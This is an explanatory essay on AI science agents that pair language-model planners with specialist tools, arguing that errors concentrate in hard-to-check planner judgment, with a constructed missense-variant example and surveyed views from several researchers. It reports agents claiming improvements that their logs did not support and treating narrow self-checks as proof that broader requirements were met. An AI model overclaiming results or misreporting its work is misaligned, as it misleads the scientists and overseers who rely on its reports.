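# Checkable tool outputs and uncheckable planner judgment in AI science agents

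## How a hybrid science agent divides the work

A hybrid science agent uses a general language model to plan scientific work and specialist tools to carry out parts of it. The language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, is called the planner. It chooses the questions, selects the tools and interprets the results. A specialist tool is a program or model built for one scientific task. For example, AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein, and a docking program estimates how a small molecule would sit in a protein's pocket. The scaffold, which developers often call the harness, is an ordinary program that runs around the planner, formatting prompts, routing tool calls and storing results.

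Computational scientists chained such tools together long before language models existed. In a conventional screening pipeline, a person fixes the order of the calculations in advance, and changing it midway requires either extra code or someone to step in. *El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement for drug discovery. Specialist tools still do the calculations, but a language model chooses which to run, reads the results and decides when to revise the list of candidate molecules. Those decisions used to take a lot of an expert's time.

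People can often check a tool's output, for example by comparing a predicted structure with a measured one. It is much harder to check whether the planner asked the right question, chose the right tool and drew the right conclusion. This raises the worry that hybrids concentrate the hard-to-oversee part of science in the general model, even though their tools are well tested. Whether they do depends first on who does what during a run.

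### One run, from request to answer

*SciToolAgent* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for biology, chemistry and materials science that consists of a Planner, an Executor and a Summarizer. It has over 500 tools, while most earlier agents had fewer than twenty. In one demonstration, a user asked it to generate new protein sequences of particular types (helices, sheets or a mixture) and analyze their stability.

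The Planner works from a shortlist of tools drawn from a graph that Ding and colleagues built by hand. The graph records each tool's function, inputs, outputs and dependencies on other tools. A search finds the five tools whose descriptions are most similar to the request, then looks up to three links away in the graph for tools that would complement them. It ranks the resulting pairs by the product of two similarity scores, one for the first tool alone and one for the two descriptions joined together, and keeps the top ten. The language model then composes an ordered chain from these pairs. In the chain for the protein request, Chroma generated sequences and a second model estimated the force needed to unfold them. ESMFold then predicted their structures, another program computed how those structures vibrate, and a last one measured their helix and sheet content.

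The Executor works through the chain. At each step, a language model extracts the tool's inputs from the request and the context, and the program calls the tool and logs the call. If the call returns an error, the Executor adjusts the inputs and tries again. The Summarizer then collects the outputs, looks for conflicts between them and writes the answer. It also judges whether the run has solved the problem, and if not, it asks the Planner for another chain. In the protein case, the last tool partly checked the first by showing whether the sequences had the helices and sheets that the user wanted. But it showed this only for ESMFold's predicted structures, and nobody had made the proteins themselves.

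All three parts run on language models and make scientific decisions, so "planner" in the general sense must cover all three. The rest of the system, which consists of the graph search, the tool calls, the log and the retry rules, is the scaffold. This matches common practice. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that planners in mainstream systems are mostly language models and that their work includes reflection and verification as well as planning.

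Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents that reason by acting, write one turn of such a loop as a product of two probabilities:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history of the run so far, z is the reasoning the model produces next, and a is the action it then takes, such as a tool call or a final answer. The specialist tool appears in neither factor. Its output is added to h as an observation for the next turn. An accurate output therefore gives the planner better information, but the planner still has to choose the calculation and interpret the result.

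Hybrid agents differ in how they divide work between the language model and ordinary code. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (Liang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent in which a small language model writes the whole plan at the start as an ordered list of tool calls. Before anything runs, code checks that every tool exists, that its arguments have the right form and that the steps come in a workable order. In Müller and colleagues' system, a single request can start calculations on 200 molecules without a separate model decision for each. The planner gets back a short summary and has to query a database for more information.

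*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a director model that handles only the scientific content while other agents search and compute. The system's execution agent accounted for 87.5 to 94.6 percent of the classifiable calls in three case studies. It is an autonomous coding agent that runs statistical tests, fits models and follows up on intermediate results, so the director delegates some of the judgment along with the task. Other designers try to prevent this. The planner's instructions in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), a study of agent teams, include the line "A plan is decision-complete when the executor needs ZERO judgment calls".

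### Framing, selection and interpretation

Planner judgment has three parts, and they differ a good deal in how easily an outsider can get at them.

Problem framing means choosing the question, what counts as an answer, and what to leave out. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) presents a system that does this in a separate step. If a user asks how a gene mutation leads to drug resistance, for example, one model turns the request into structured objectives, and a retrieval step narrows the tools to match before planning begins. Later steps are unlikely to restore anything the objectives omit. In Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, a team of agents for drug research, the coordinating model settles the scope with the user, which gives a person at least one chance to object.

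Framing also covers the meaning of words like "best". Liang and colleagues asked their agent for molecules against CDK2, a protein target for drugs. It generated twenty and ranked them by a score that gave 70 percent of the weight to predicted activity against the target and 30 percent to general physical and chemical suitability. A chemist who worried more about suitability would choose other weights and might get another winner from the same correct predictions. (In this system the weights sat in a rule-based ranking program, so not all framing happens inside a language model.)

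Tool selection is the choice of tool, settings and inputs for a step. It is the easiest of the three to score if someone has written down the correct plan. Liang and colleagues' best small model reproduced the exact sequence of tools for 97.9 percent of 47 test requests. When they kept every tool sequence in the test out of the training data, their three models scored only 45 to 55 percent. Even this harder test does not measure framing, because the researchers fixed each tool sequence first and then had another model write requests to fit it. This guaranteed that every request had a correct plan, unlike an open research question.

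In interpretation, the planner uses tool outputs to make a claim about the world. For example, a docking score describes a computer model of a molecule in a model of an enzyme's pocket. The planner has to justify concluding from that score that the real compound will block the enzyme in test tubes and cells.

### Checking the answer and checking the work

An outcome check tests the final result by comparing it with a known answer, running a proof checker or doing an experiment. A process check inspects the steps and reasons that led to the result, usually from the trace, which is the stored record of prompts, tool calls, outputs, code and written reasoning. Ding and colleagues used both on 531 test questions, comparing the agent's final answers with standard answers, and its choice and order of tools with plans that human experts had verified.

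Most benchmarks rely on outcome checks because they are simple and comparable across systems. But a system can reach a right answer through memorization, spurious correlation or reasoning errors that happen to cancel, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This weakness also affects training. *GroundEval* (2026) credits an earlier paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with showing that feedback on final answers alone can reward incorrect reasoning. Where no reference answer exists, there may be nothing to compare the outcome with, and Liang and colleagues warn that a bad intermediate step can spread through later calculations while the final answer still looks plausible.

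Some recent benchmarks therefore score the agent's work as well as its answer. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test for agents in earth science, gives equal weight to the correctness of the answer and to the documented process, but no credit merely for following a prescribed path. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) assess only the work. Their software turns a run's log into a graph that links each proposition the agent stated to the actions that tested it. The agent's prose can add a proposition to the graph, but only evidence from an action that ran can support or refute it. They applied the method to 119 existing runs on tasks in language-model training and chip design. The logged results supported only 16 to 29 percent of the improvements that agents claimed.

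A process check found this striking gap without an answer key. But the check compares what an agent asserted with what it ran, so it can't detect a missing experiment that the agent never thought of and the log doesn't mention.

### A constructed example: the variant that folds correctly

The following case is invented, but the task is ordinary. *ToolUniverse* (2025), which describes a platform of tools for AI scientists, lists a ready-made skill for proposing how a missense variant causes disease. *Gemini for Science* (Kohli and Matias, May 2026) reported that a Google team had used an agent's database and tool skills to look for mechanisms behind a rare disease caused by mutations in the AK2 gene.

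A geneticist gives an agent a missense variant, a DNA change that swaps one amino acid in a protein for another, and asks why it causes disease. The planner decides to check whether the swap damages the protein's fold. It calls a structure predictor, which returns a shape almost identical to the normal one. It then calls a stability predictor, which estimates a change in folding free energy of 0.3 kilocalories per mole, a negligible loss of stability. Both outputs are correct, but the planner wrongly concludes from them that the variant is harmless.

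The swapped amino acid is on the part of the protein's surface that binds a partner protein. The variant folds well but no longer binds the partner, and this loss of binding causes the disease.

| Step | What the agent did | What a checker could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Replaced "why does this cause disease?" with "does this damage the fold?" | No calculation settles it; a biologist could object that binding is missing |
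| Tool selection | Chose a structure predictor and a stability predictor, with the protein alone as input | Both tools suit the narrowed question, and the inputs are valid |
| Structure prediction | Obtained a near-normal shape | Correct, by comparison with a measured structure |
| Stability calculation | Obtained 0.3 kilocalories per mole | Correct, by comparison with a laboratory measurement |
| Interpretation | Went from "stable" to "harmless" | The claim exceeds the evidence; patient data would contradict it |

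The error began when the question was framed around the fold, which left the partner protein out of the inputs. Improving either predictor could not have fixed that omission. The planner then turned it into a false statement when interpreting the results. If the planner had written "loss of stability does not explain this disease", the run would have been incomplete but true, and the geneticist would have known to look elsewhere.

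A process check could catch the last step, the conclusion that the variant is "harmless". One of Shi and colleagues' measures checks whether a stated belief claims more than the results showed, and this one does. The conclusion also contradicts the request, in which the geneticist said that the variant causes disease. A component like SciToolAgent's Summarizer, which judges whether a run has solved the problem, would have had enough information to detect that contradiction. Detecting a problem in how the agent framed the question, though, requires knowing what else it could have asked.

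In *Allostery is a widespread cause of loss-of-function variant pathogenicity*, Liao and Lehner (2026) describe three main ways a missense variant can impair a protein: it can destabilize the whole fold, disrupt the active or binding site directly, or disturb the protein's function from a distance. The constructed planner tested for only one of them. Real proteins also lose function in ways that stability doesn't explain. In BRCA1, a DNA-repair protein, Liao and Lehner found that variants with more loss of function than their predicted stability would explain cluster at sites that include the surface where BRCA1 binds its partner BARD1. *Extensive disruption of protein interactions by genetic variants* (2019) reported laboratory tests of 278 variants. Those that broke protein interactions seldom made the protein itself unstable.

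Estimates of how often reduced protein stability is the cause of disease vary with the method. *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, a large experimental survey, found that 60 percent of disease-causing missense variants reduce stability. Liao and Lehner's figures range from 48 percent in computational predictions to 56 percent in measurements on full-length proteins.

Their data also show how checking only the outcome could make the faulty reasoning look better than it is. They ran a stability predictor on 102,056 variants with clinical labels, counting a variant as destabilizing above 1 kilocalorie per mole. The predictor flagged 48.4 percent of the disease-causing variants and 8.8 percent of the benign ones. On these figures, an agent that called every flagged variant harmful and every other variant harmless would be right about 78 percent of the time, partly because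 69 percent of the variants are benign. It would be wrong slightly more than half the time on the disease-causing variants, the kind the geneticist asked about.

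## Four views on where the risk lies

In the invented variant case, both predictors were right, but the agent still told the geneticist something false. Researchers disagree about how much harm this kind of failure will do and how to remedy it. One view is that hybrids concentrate the uncheckable part of science in the general model. A second is that experiments will expose a planner's mistakes, and a third is that a record should tie every claim to its evidence. The fourth is that tools already constrain planners, and that human science has always relied on judgment nobody could verify.

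### The argument that judgment concentrates in the planner

The first view draws on three papers from 2026. In outline:

1. A hybrid's conclusion is sound only if the planner frames the problem, selects the tools and interprets the outputs well, and the tools also work.
2. People can test a specialist tool against measurements or known answers, and developers use those tests to improve it.
3. On an open question, nobody has an answer key for the planner's judgment.
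4. The planner is a general language model, and outsiders can see little of how it reaches a decision.

As tools get better, a larger share of the remaining error comes from the planner's judgment, which is the part of the system that outsiders can least inspect.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examine the lack of an answer key in *Autonomous Research Agents*, asking of each system what decides whether a result is acceptable. AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only algebraically valid candidates. An agent connected to a laboratory has its results checked by measurement. But agents that string together scientific tools and databases mostly rely on the language model's own opinion of the output. ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, was one of these, and its developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones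 when it graded its own work. GPT-4 is several generations old, so that failure is weak evidence about today's planners. The arrangement is still common, though, and Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues think a discovery deserves trust when something other than the model decides whether the result is acceptable.

Adding a second agent as critic may not help much. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a critic chooses among proposals the underlying model has already produced. The critic can rank those proposals better, but it can't make the model more likely to propose an explanation missing from them.

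DENDRAL, a program from 1965, worked out molecular structures from mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that didn't fit, and a chemist could follow every step. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, contrast it with language-model agents, whose route to a conclusion mostly can't be inspected. After testing agents in eight domains, they concluded that the knowledge these agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". They are also concerned about future problems, because if an agent got the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, nobody knows how it will do on a question where the evidence it ignores is decisive.

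### A model of where the errors fall

These premises say nothing about the size of the effect. A simple model gives some idea:

P(sound conclusion) = P(framing) × P(selection) × P(tools) × P(interpretation)

Each factor is the chance that one part of the run goes right. P(tools) is the chance that every tool output is correct for the input it received. In a run with twenty tool calls, each call has to be right about 99.95 percent of the time for P(tools) to reach 0.99.

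Suppose the planner scores 0.9 on framing, 0.9 on selection and 0.8 on interpretation (these numbers are made up). The table shows what happens when the tools improve from 0.80 to 0.99 and the planner stays the same.

| Out of 100 runs | Tools at 0.80 | Tools at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusion | 52 | 64 |
| Unsound, with at least one wrong tool output | 20 | 1 |
| Unsound, with every tool output correct | 28 | 35 |
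| Share of unsound conclusions reached with every tool output correct | 58% | 97% |

Better tools improved the agent, reducing unsound conclusions from 48 to 36. The planner did not get worse, since it makes at least one mistake in about 35 runs in either column. The rise from 28 to 35 comes from runs that used to contain both a tool error and a judgment error and now contain only the judgment error.

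Checking the tools becomes less useful as they improve. With tools at 0.80, a reviewer who verified every output would find 20 of the 48 unsound runs. With tools at 0.99, the same work would find only one of 36. In both columns, a run that passes the check still has a 35 percent chance of being unsound, so well-tested tools are not a good reason to trust a run. Improving the tools further would also help little. Perfect tools would bring soundness to 65 percent, while raising interpretation from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring it to 72 percent.

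The factors don't succeed or fail independently, as multiplying them assumes. In the variant case, the narrow framing caused the bad choice of inputs, and a question from an unfamiliar field probably makes all three judgments worse. When mistakes occur in the same runs, they spoil fewer runs. With the same individual rates, all three judgments could succeed together in as many as 80 runs out of 100, if the mistakes overlap completely, or as few as 60, if they never coincide. With the better tools, the share of sound conclusions could therefore be anywhere from 59 to 79 percent. Between 95 and 98 percent of the unsound conclusions would still come from runs in which every tool output was correct.

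The model is harder to apply when the tools and the judgments affect each other. A planner that chooses an input outside a tool's validity domain lowers P(tools). A planner can also mistake a tool failure for a finding. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a 2026 report on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that language models tend to read signal in errors and to be too optimistic about mediocre results. The link can also help, as when a surprising output makes the planner question its framing. If better tools raised interpretation from 0.8 to 0.9 in this way, the agent would reach the 72 percent mentioned above, but 96 percent of its remaining unsound conclusions would still be based on correct tool outputs.

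A check is least likely to be independent when the planner checks its own work. If interpretation went wrong in 20 percent of runs and a separate check missed a fifth of those errors, 4 percent of runs would keep an undetected error. If the check had the same blind spot as the planner, the figure would stay at 20 percent. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open research problems, describes a similar problem, in which agents treated limited checks as evidence that they had met much broader requirements. In one case, an agent kept relying on its own checker in later reviews without checking whether it covered the original plan, and the required experiments stayed missing. Outside criticism doesn't necessarily correct this. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents received critical reviews from other AI systems but did not rethink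 the premise of their data or methods in response.

### Two senses of concentration

The 97 percent in the table is a share of the remaining error. A human laboratory with near-perfect instruments would also have a high share, because its scientists would make most of the remaining mistakes. Any improvement in tools concentrates the remaining error in this way, which is a reason to move the checking effort to where the errors are rather than to want worse tools.

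Concentration can also mean that many projects get their errors from the same opaque component. Suppose ten laboratories study the same disease, and each has a one-in-ten chance of framing the question so that it misses the true mechanism. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same planner with the same blind spot, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of laboratories that go wrong is one in both cases, but with a shared planner, when one laboratory goes wrong, no other has framed the question differently and got a conflicting answer.

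Real projects fall somewhere between these extremes, since laboratories give their planners different prompts, data and supervision. Buying from different vendors may help less than expected. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar ideas when given hypothesis-generation tasks in two natural-science domains. They think a likely cause is the stage of training that adjusts models toward answers human raters prefer, because raters tend to prefer the familiar. In the search for solid battery electrolytes, for instance, they expect models to keep proposing well-known families of material. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West had raised the same worry in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, a debate published by Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025). They warned that if many scientists use one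 or a few models, science may repeatedly get similar hypotheses instead of the variety it once got from a whole community.

One advantage of having the errors in one place is that a developer who finds a fault in a widely used planner can fix it for everyone, which nobody can do for a bad habit spread over a thousand laboratories. But a fault that every user shares is harder to notice.

### Narrow tools as a substitute for general AI

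Where judgment happens matters a great deal to people who want society to build narrow AI tools and hold off on general AI. One prominent advocate is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute. In a talk covered by Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he argued that "tool AI" could deliver an inspiring future and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do virtually all tasks, was unnecessary. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, Tegmark classifies AI systems by how many of three powers they have: intelligence in a domain, generality and autonomy. In his view, systems with one or two, such as AlphaFold or a self-driving car, complement people, while a system with all three could replace them.

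A hybrid science agent can combine domain intelligence, generality and autonomy using parts that look harmless individually. AlphaFold provides the domain intelligence and a language model provides the generality. If the scaffold lets the planner run without supervision, the system also has autonomy. A policy that approves each tool separately could therefore miss the combination it was meant to control.

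In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that systems for predicting protein structures or detecting cancer are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. They suggest that a general, non-agentic AI could generate training data for such narrow systems, in domains chosen to exclude skills like hacking and persuasion. They conclude that the safest AI is strictly non-agentic. This is a plausible way to get good tools, but it leaves the same gap, because somebody still has to plan the research. If a developer repeatedly asks the non-agentic model for the next step and carries out whatever it proposes, the resulting loop acts as a planner.

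In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of separate services. Soares expected that either the services would leave out the central part of intelligence and turn out irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of aligning AI with human goals. In an AI science agent, that service would be the planner. But Soares was worried about a system with dangerous goals, while the concentration argument is about mistakes. A planner can make mistakes that nobody can trace without having any goals of its own, so evidence of poor scientific judgment doesn't show that an agent is dangerous in Soares's sense.

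Some advocates of narrow tools reply that people should remain the planners. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts composite systems that are general and capable as a whole, as long as no component comes close to AGI, people stay centrally involved, and nobody delegates key decisions to the AI. Better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, Aguirre writes, because "we have those!" On this view, developers shouldn't build an AI planner into a hybrid system at all. Aguirre acknowledges that this would slow progress. He also observes that current AI systems are already reasonably capable of working out what a task needs, which is why developers are tempted to let them do it. Bender, Bergstrom and West also favor narrow tools, but for reasons of quality. They want an ensemble of small models, each built and evaluated for a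 specific task, because such models are easier to interpret. Eric Schulz and co-authors, who took the opposite side in the same debate, answer that scientists adopt language models because one tool does many jobs, and that few applications justify the time it takes to develop and learn a purpose-built tool.

Drexler's reply accepts capable AI planners and changes the structure around them. His 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute had described general intelligence as a range of services arising from automated research and development. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. Services that look separate can share one such model. Drexler has since proposed an "open agency," in which several generative models propose plans, different systems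 criticize them, and task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* assigns the choice among plans to people, with AI advisers to point out problems and trade-offs. Trust then comes from the structure, so not every component has to be reliable.

Drexler says explicitly that this divides roles, not competence, so a large and arbitrarily capable model could fill any of them. He can therefore accept that planning takes general intelligence and still claim that it can happen in the open. Other components have to act on a plan, so it can't stay hidden inside a model, and people can reject a poorly explained plan.

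This answers the variant case well. A second planner might have proposed testing binding, and anyone comparing the two plans would have noticed the difference. But it depends on the planners being different. If Bisht and colleagues are right about convergence, proposals from three vendors may all be about the fold.

### Experiment as the final judge

Many scientists would say that the concentration argument is about the wrong stage, because a hypothesis still has to survive a test even if the planner had poor reasons for proposing it. King (2026), who led the Robot Scientist project, makes this case in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. The project's first machine, Adam, studied the genes of baker's yeast. It stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and used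 the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Its successor, Eve, applied a similar cycle to drug screening.

King's underlying reason is that "nature is honest". Experiments can be noisy and models incomplete, but an AI scientist doesn't face an opponent who feeds it false information, as an AI adviser in business or war might. So an agent that keeps testing its ideas should eventually find its mistakes without anyone needing to look inside the planner.

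This has worked very well in mathematics and computing, where systems can generate many candidates and check each one with very little effort. They have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik, Ada Fang and three others (2026) want the same cycle for biomedicine but admit that the conditions are worse. Each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question, so an agent has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

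Bisht and colleagues compare checking in mathematics and materials science. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. In materials science, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result before it counts as evidence. This interpretation matters for this view because it brings planner judgment back into the check. For example, the robotic A-Lab synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds. But as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues note, its success depended on correctly identifying what it had made, and later scrutiny raised doubts about those identifications.

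Experiments are also less useful when the agent never considered the true explanation. An agent that updates probabilities as Adam did moves belief only among the hypotheses on its list, so no result can favor a true hypothesis that isn't there. At most, an experiment can produce data that every listed hypothesis made unlikely, and the agent then has to treat that as a reason to look further. In the variant case, a test of the protein's function in cells would have shown at once that "harmless" was wrong, but it would not have revealed the missing partner protein. King acknowledges a related limit, that people remain better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

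### A link from every claim to its evidence

Another group would rather not wait for the experiment. They argue that if an agent has to show where each claim came from, a reader can check its work much as an accountant checks a company's books, without knowing what anyone was thinking. In *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) announced an AI scientist and called its reports "fully auditable", saying that readers can trace every conclusion to specific lines of code or passages in the literature.

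Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, turn the idea into a rule with two parts. Every claim must carry a recorded chain of evidence, and that chain must support the claim. Claims include references, reported numbers, conclusions and descriptions of methods. They compare the rule to the standard guarantees for reliable database transactions, which specify what must be true of the result but not how engineers should achieve it. Their prototype attaches the evidence when it makes the claim, because an agent that writes first and looks for support afterwards can attach a source that doesn't quite fit. A separate component then compares each claim with its source. If the claim says more than the source supports, the system restates it more cautiously.

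Ordinary scientific ethics provides some support for this view. In the debate that Binz and colleagues published, Marco Marelli and co-authors ask researchers to release their prompts and the model's responses where they can. Because nobody can fully trace a language model's output to its training data, they think readers deserve at least a warning and a record. They also advise researchers to fix their quality criteria before using the model, as software engineers do. This goes a little further than linking claims to sources, since a criterion written down in advance can reveal that a planner changed the question without reporting it.

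The weakness of a chain of evidence is that it can't show whether a finding is relevant. Like other checks on a trace, it also can't reveal a question that the agent didn't investigate. Rodriques and Hinks say that their system often pursues unproductive tangents or findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and each of those findings could have a flawless chain of evidence.

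### Tools as a check, and the human comparison

The last view is that a planner doesn't make hard decisions alone, because tools act as an external check on its reasoning. Corin Wagen, who builds simulation software for chemists at the company Rowan and admits to a bias in favor of tools, argues this in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"*. For example, a planner may be confident that a molecule fits into a protein's pocket, and a docking program can show that it is too big. Wagen adds that docking is a poor guide to how strongly a molecule binds, so this check is limited. Wagen compares tools to the automatic checks that programmers run on AI-written code. The model has no control over those checks, so they catch its trivial errors.

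Tools also take some decisions away from the planner. To simulate how a protein and a drug molecule move together, someone has to prepare the structure, add missing hydrogen atoms, choose equations for the forces between atoms, set the temperature control and decide how long the simulation should settle before measurements begin. A planner that starts from scratch makes all these choices itself. In a well-designed tool, a specialist who has thought about them for years has already made most of them, and users can question that specialist and test the defaults. This is a problem for the concentration argument, which treats a tool as something that only calculates. Better defaults leave the planner less to decide in tool selection, so P(selection) in the model should rise along with P(tools). Good defaults help much less with framing, because a simulation tool will still run if the planner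 has chosen the wrong protein.

Wagen also argues that tool calls make a readable log. Chemists know what each calculation is for, so they can often tell what an agent is trying to do from the calculations it runs. Some drug companies already run the same set of simulations on every molecule their chemists design, so an agent that uses that set is easy to compare with those chemists.

The other half of this view concerns human scientists, who also make judgments they can't fully explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that some practical knowledge can't be put into words, and Bisht and colleagues give the example of an experienced researcher who recognizes that a result looks too clean but can't say exactly why. Scientists also rely on colleagues whose work they can't check. John Hardwig made that dependence central to two essays, *Epistemic dependence* (1985) and *The role of trust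 in knowledge* (1991), which now appear in discussions of AI such as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026). If science has managed with unverifiable human judgment for centuries, it seems unfair to demand proof of good judgment from a planner.

Schulz and co-authors draw the practical conclusion. Working with a language model, they write in Binz and colleagues, isn't fundamentally different from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. Assistants do excellent work and also make mistakes, and sometimes they fabricate things. Science already has rules for this: check information whatever its source, describe your methods, and take responsibility for what you publish. They see no need for new ones. (They had a language model write the first draft of their own contribution from meeting notes.)

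Two replies to the human comparison seem strong. Ríos-García and colleagues note that human judgment operates inside institutions. A scientist who keeps misjudging evidence runs into peer review and failed replications, and eventually loses their reputation, which an agent doesn't have. Bender, Bergstrom and West add that people can take responsibility for a mistake and learn from it, whereas a tool just produces errors that its user has to understand. Schulz and co-authors can answer that the responsibility stays with the human author, as it does when a student makes the mistake. That works as long as the author can check the work, but a supervisor who can ask one student a lot of questions can't do the same for a thousand agent runs a week.

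History doesn't settle the comparison either. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues use the case to suggest that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the result. But human experts wrote that literature, and many of them wanted to discard the result too. The finding survived because one person judged differently from the rest, which supports the worry about a shared planner more than it supports any general claim about human judgment.

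### Letting people keep the choice of questions

Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman, also writing in the debate that Binz and colleagues published, want to reserve two parts of science for people. The first is deciding which problems to work on, however well an AI planner could do it. Whether a problem is interesting, significant or timely depends partly on data but also on values, and values change. Scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder or genetics through the lens of eugenics, and they accept tighter limits on animal experiments than their predecessors did. Botvinick and Gershman grant that developers may be able to align an AI system with people's current values, but they don't want such a system to steer how those values develop. The second part is understanding. They think an AI system that predicted nature accurately without adding to what people know about the mechanisms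 would miss the purpose of basic science.

This argument doesn't depend on AI being unreliable, so better planners won't refute it. But Schulz and co-authors reject it. If an AI system had a record of choosing fruitful topics and stayed within legal and ethical rules, they see no reason to turn down its help, because choosing topics is hard and people often can't predict which directions will succeed. They would judge the choices by how productive they turn out to be. Botvinick and Gershman would reply that people have to decide what counts as productive.

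A milder form of the proposal has wide support and describes much of current practice. Zitnik and co-authors imagine scientists choosing the experiments while AI maintains the record linking each result to its hypothesis. In the AI discoveries that Bisht and colleagues discuss, people still specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success. In battery research, a generative model can optimize a material for whatever property a user names, but people have to decide whether the field most needs better conductivity, a more stable interface or something a factory can make cheaply.

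Having a person choose the question only partly addresses the concentration of judgment in the planner, though. In the variant case, a person chose the question, but the planner then narrowed it. A long run involves many small framing decisions like this, and a person who approved all of them would be doing the planner's job.

The tools may also influence the choices left to people. Bisht and colleagues describe a tendency to measure what is easy to measure and then treat the rest as unimportant. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.6 percent. Under Botvinick and Gershman's arrangement, people could formally make every choice and the questions could still shift toward whatever the agents do well.

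### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and seven questions divide the views:

- How far can people check a tool's output? The concentration argument takes well-tested tools for granted. If many outputs come from inputs outside a tool's validity domain, more of the error belongs at the boundary between tool and planner than the argument allows.
- How often do correct outputs lead to unsound conclusions? The 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in the model are invented. With judgment at 0.99 on each count, there would be little left to concentrate.
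- Does the judgment sit in the model or in the scaffold? Drexler's open agency and Meng and Pfister's evidence chains both count on good structure to make up for an unreliable component. Ríos-García and colleagues think that the structure has little effect and that developers must change how they train the model.
- Is there one right judgment to check against? The model assumes that a framing is either sound or not. Botvinick and Gershman think that values partly decide which questions are worth asking, and then competent people can disagree without either side being wrong.
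- Does experiment catch bad judgment? King expects nature to correct an agent that keeps testing its ideas. Bisht and colleagues expect slow and ambiguous results that someone has to interpret.
- Can reviewers tell good judgment from bad? Schulz and co-authors rely on ordinary supervision, and Drexler relies on critics and human choosers. Both plans fail if a bad plan looks as convincing as a good one.
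- What would a useful record contain? Links from claims to evidence can expose a conclusion that goes too far. To expose a question that was too narrow, a record would also have to show which alternatives the planner considered and why it dropped them.

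## How far a tool's output can be checked

The concentration argument takes it for granted that people can test specialist tools against measurements or known answers. How true that is depends on the tool and on the case. Someone who wants to check an output can ask three questions:

1. Did the calculation run correctly?
2. Is the method accurate for a case like this one?
3. Is this the quantity that the research question needed?

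Only the first two questions concern the tool. The third depends on the planner, which decided what to calculate. In the variant case, the planner requested a predicted structure and a computed energy, and scientists have spent decades working out how to check both.

### Comparing a predicted structure with an experiment

Much of what biologists know about protein structures comes from X-ray crystallography. Researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, work out from the scattered rays where the electrons are densest, and build an atomic model that fits this density map. They can check a predicted structure by laying it over the same map.

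Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold predictions with experimental maps for 102 proteins. They calculated the maps without using the published atomic models, so that the test would not favor those models. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Some predictions had the right local shape but were slightly bent overall, and correcting for this raised the average to 0.67.

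Two experiments on the same protein also disagree a little, because its molecules can pack together differently in different crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues used such pairs as a baseline for judging AlphaFold's predictions. Backbones typically differed by 0.6 ångströms between two experiments and by 1.0 between a prediction and an experiment. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long. The difference was larger for side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often touch a drug. Even where AlphaFold was fairly confident, 7 percent of side chains clearly contradicted the data, compared with 2 percent for pairs of experiments. The rate was also 7 percent among the amino acids that the original papers discussed by name, so the predictions were no more reliable at the places biologists cared about.

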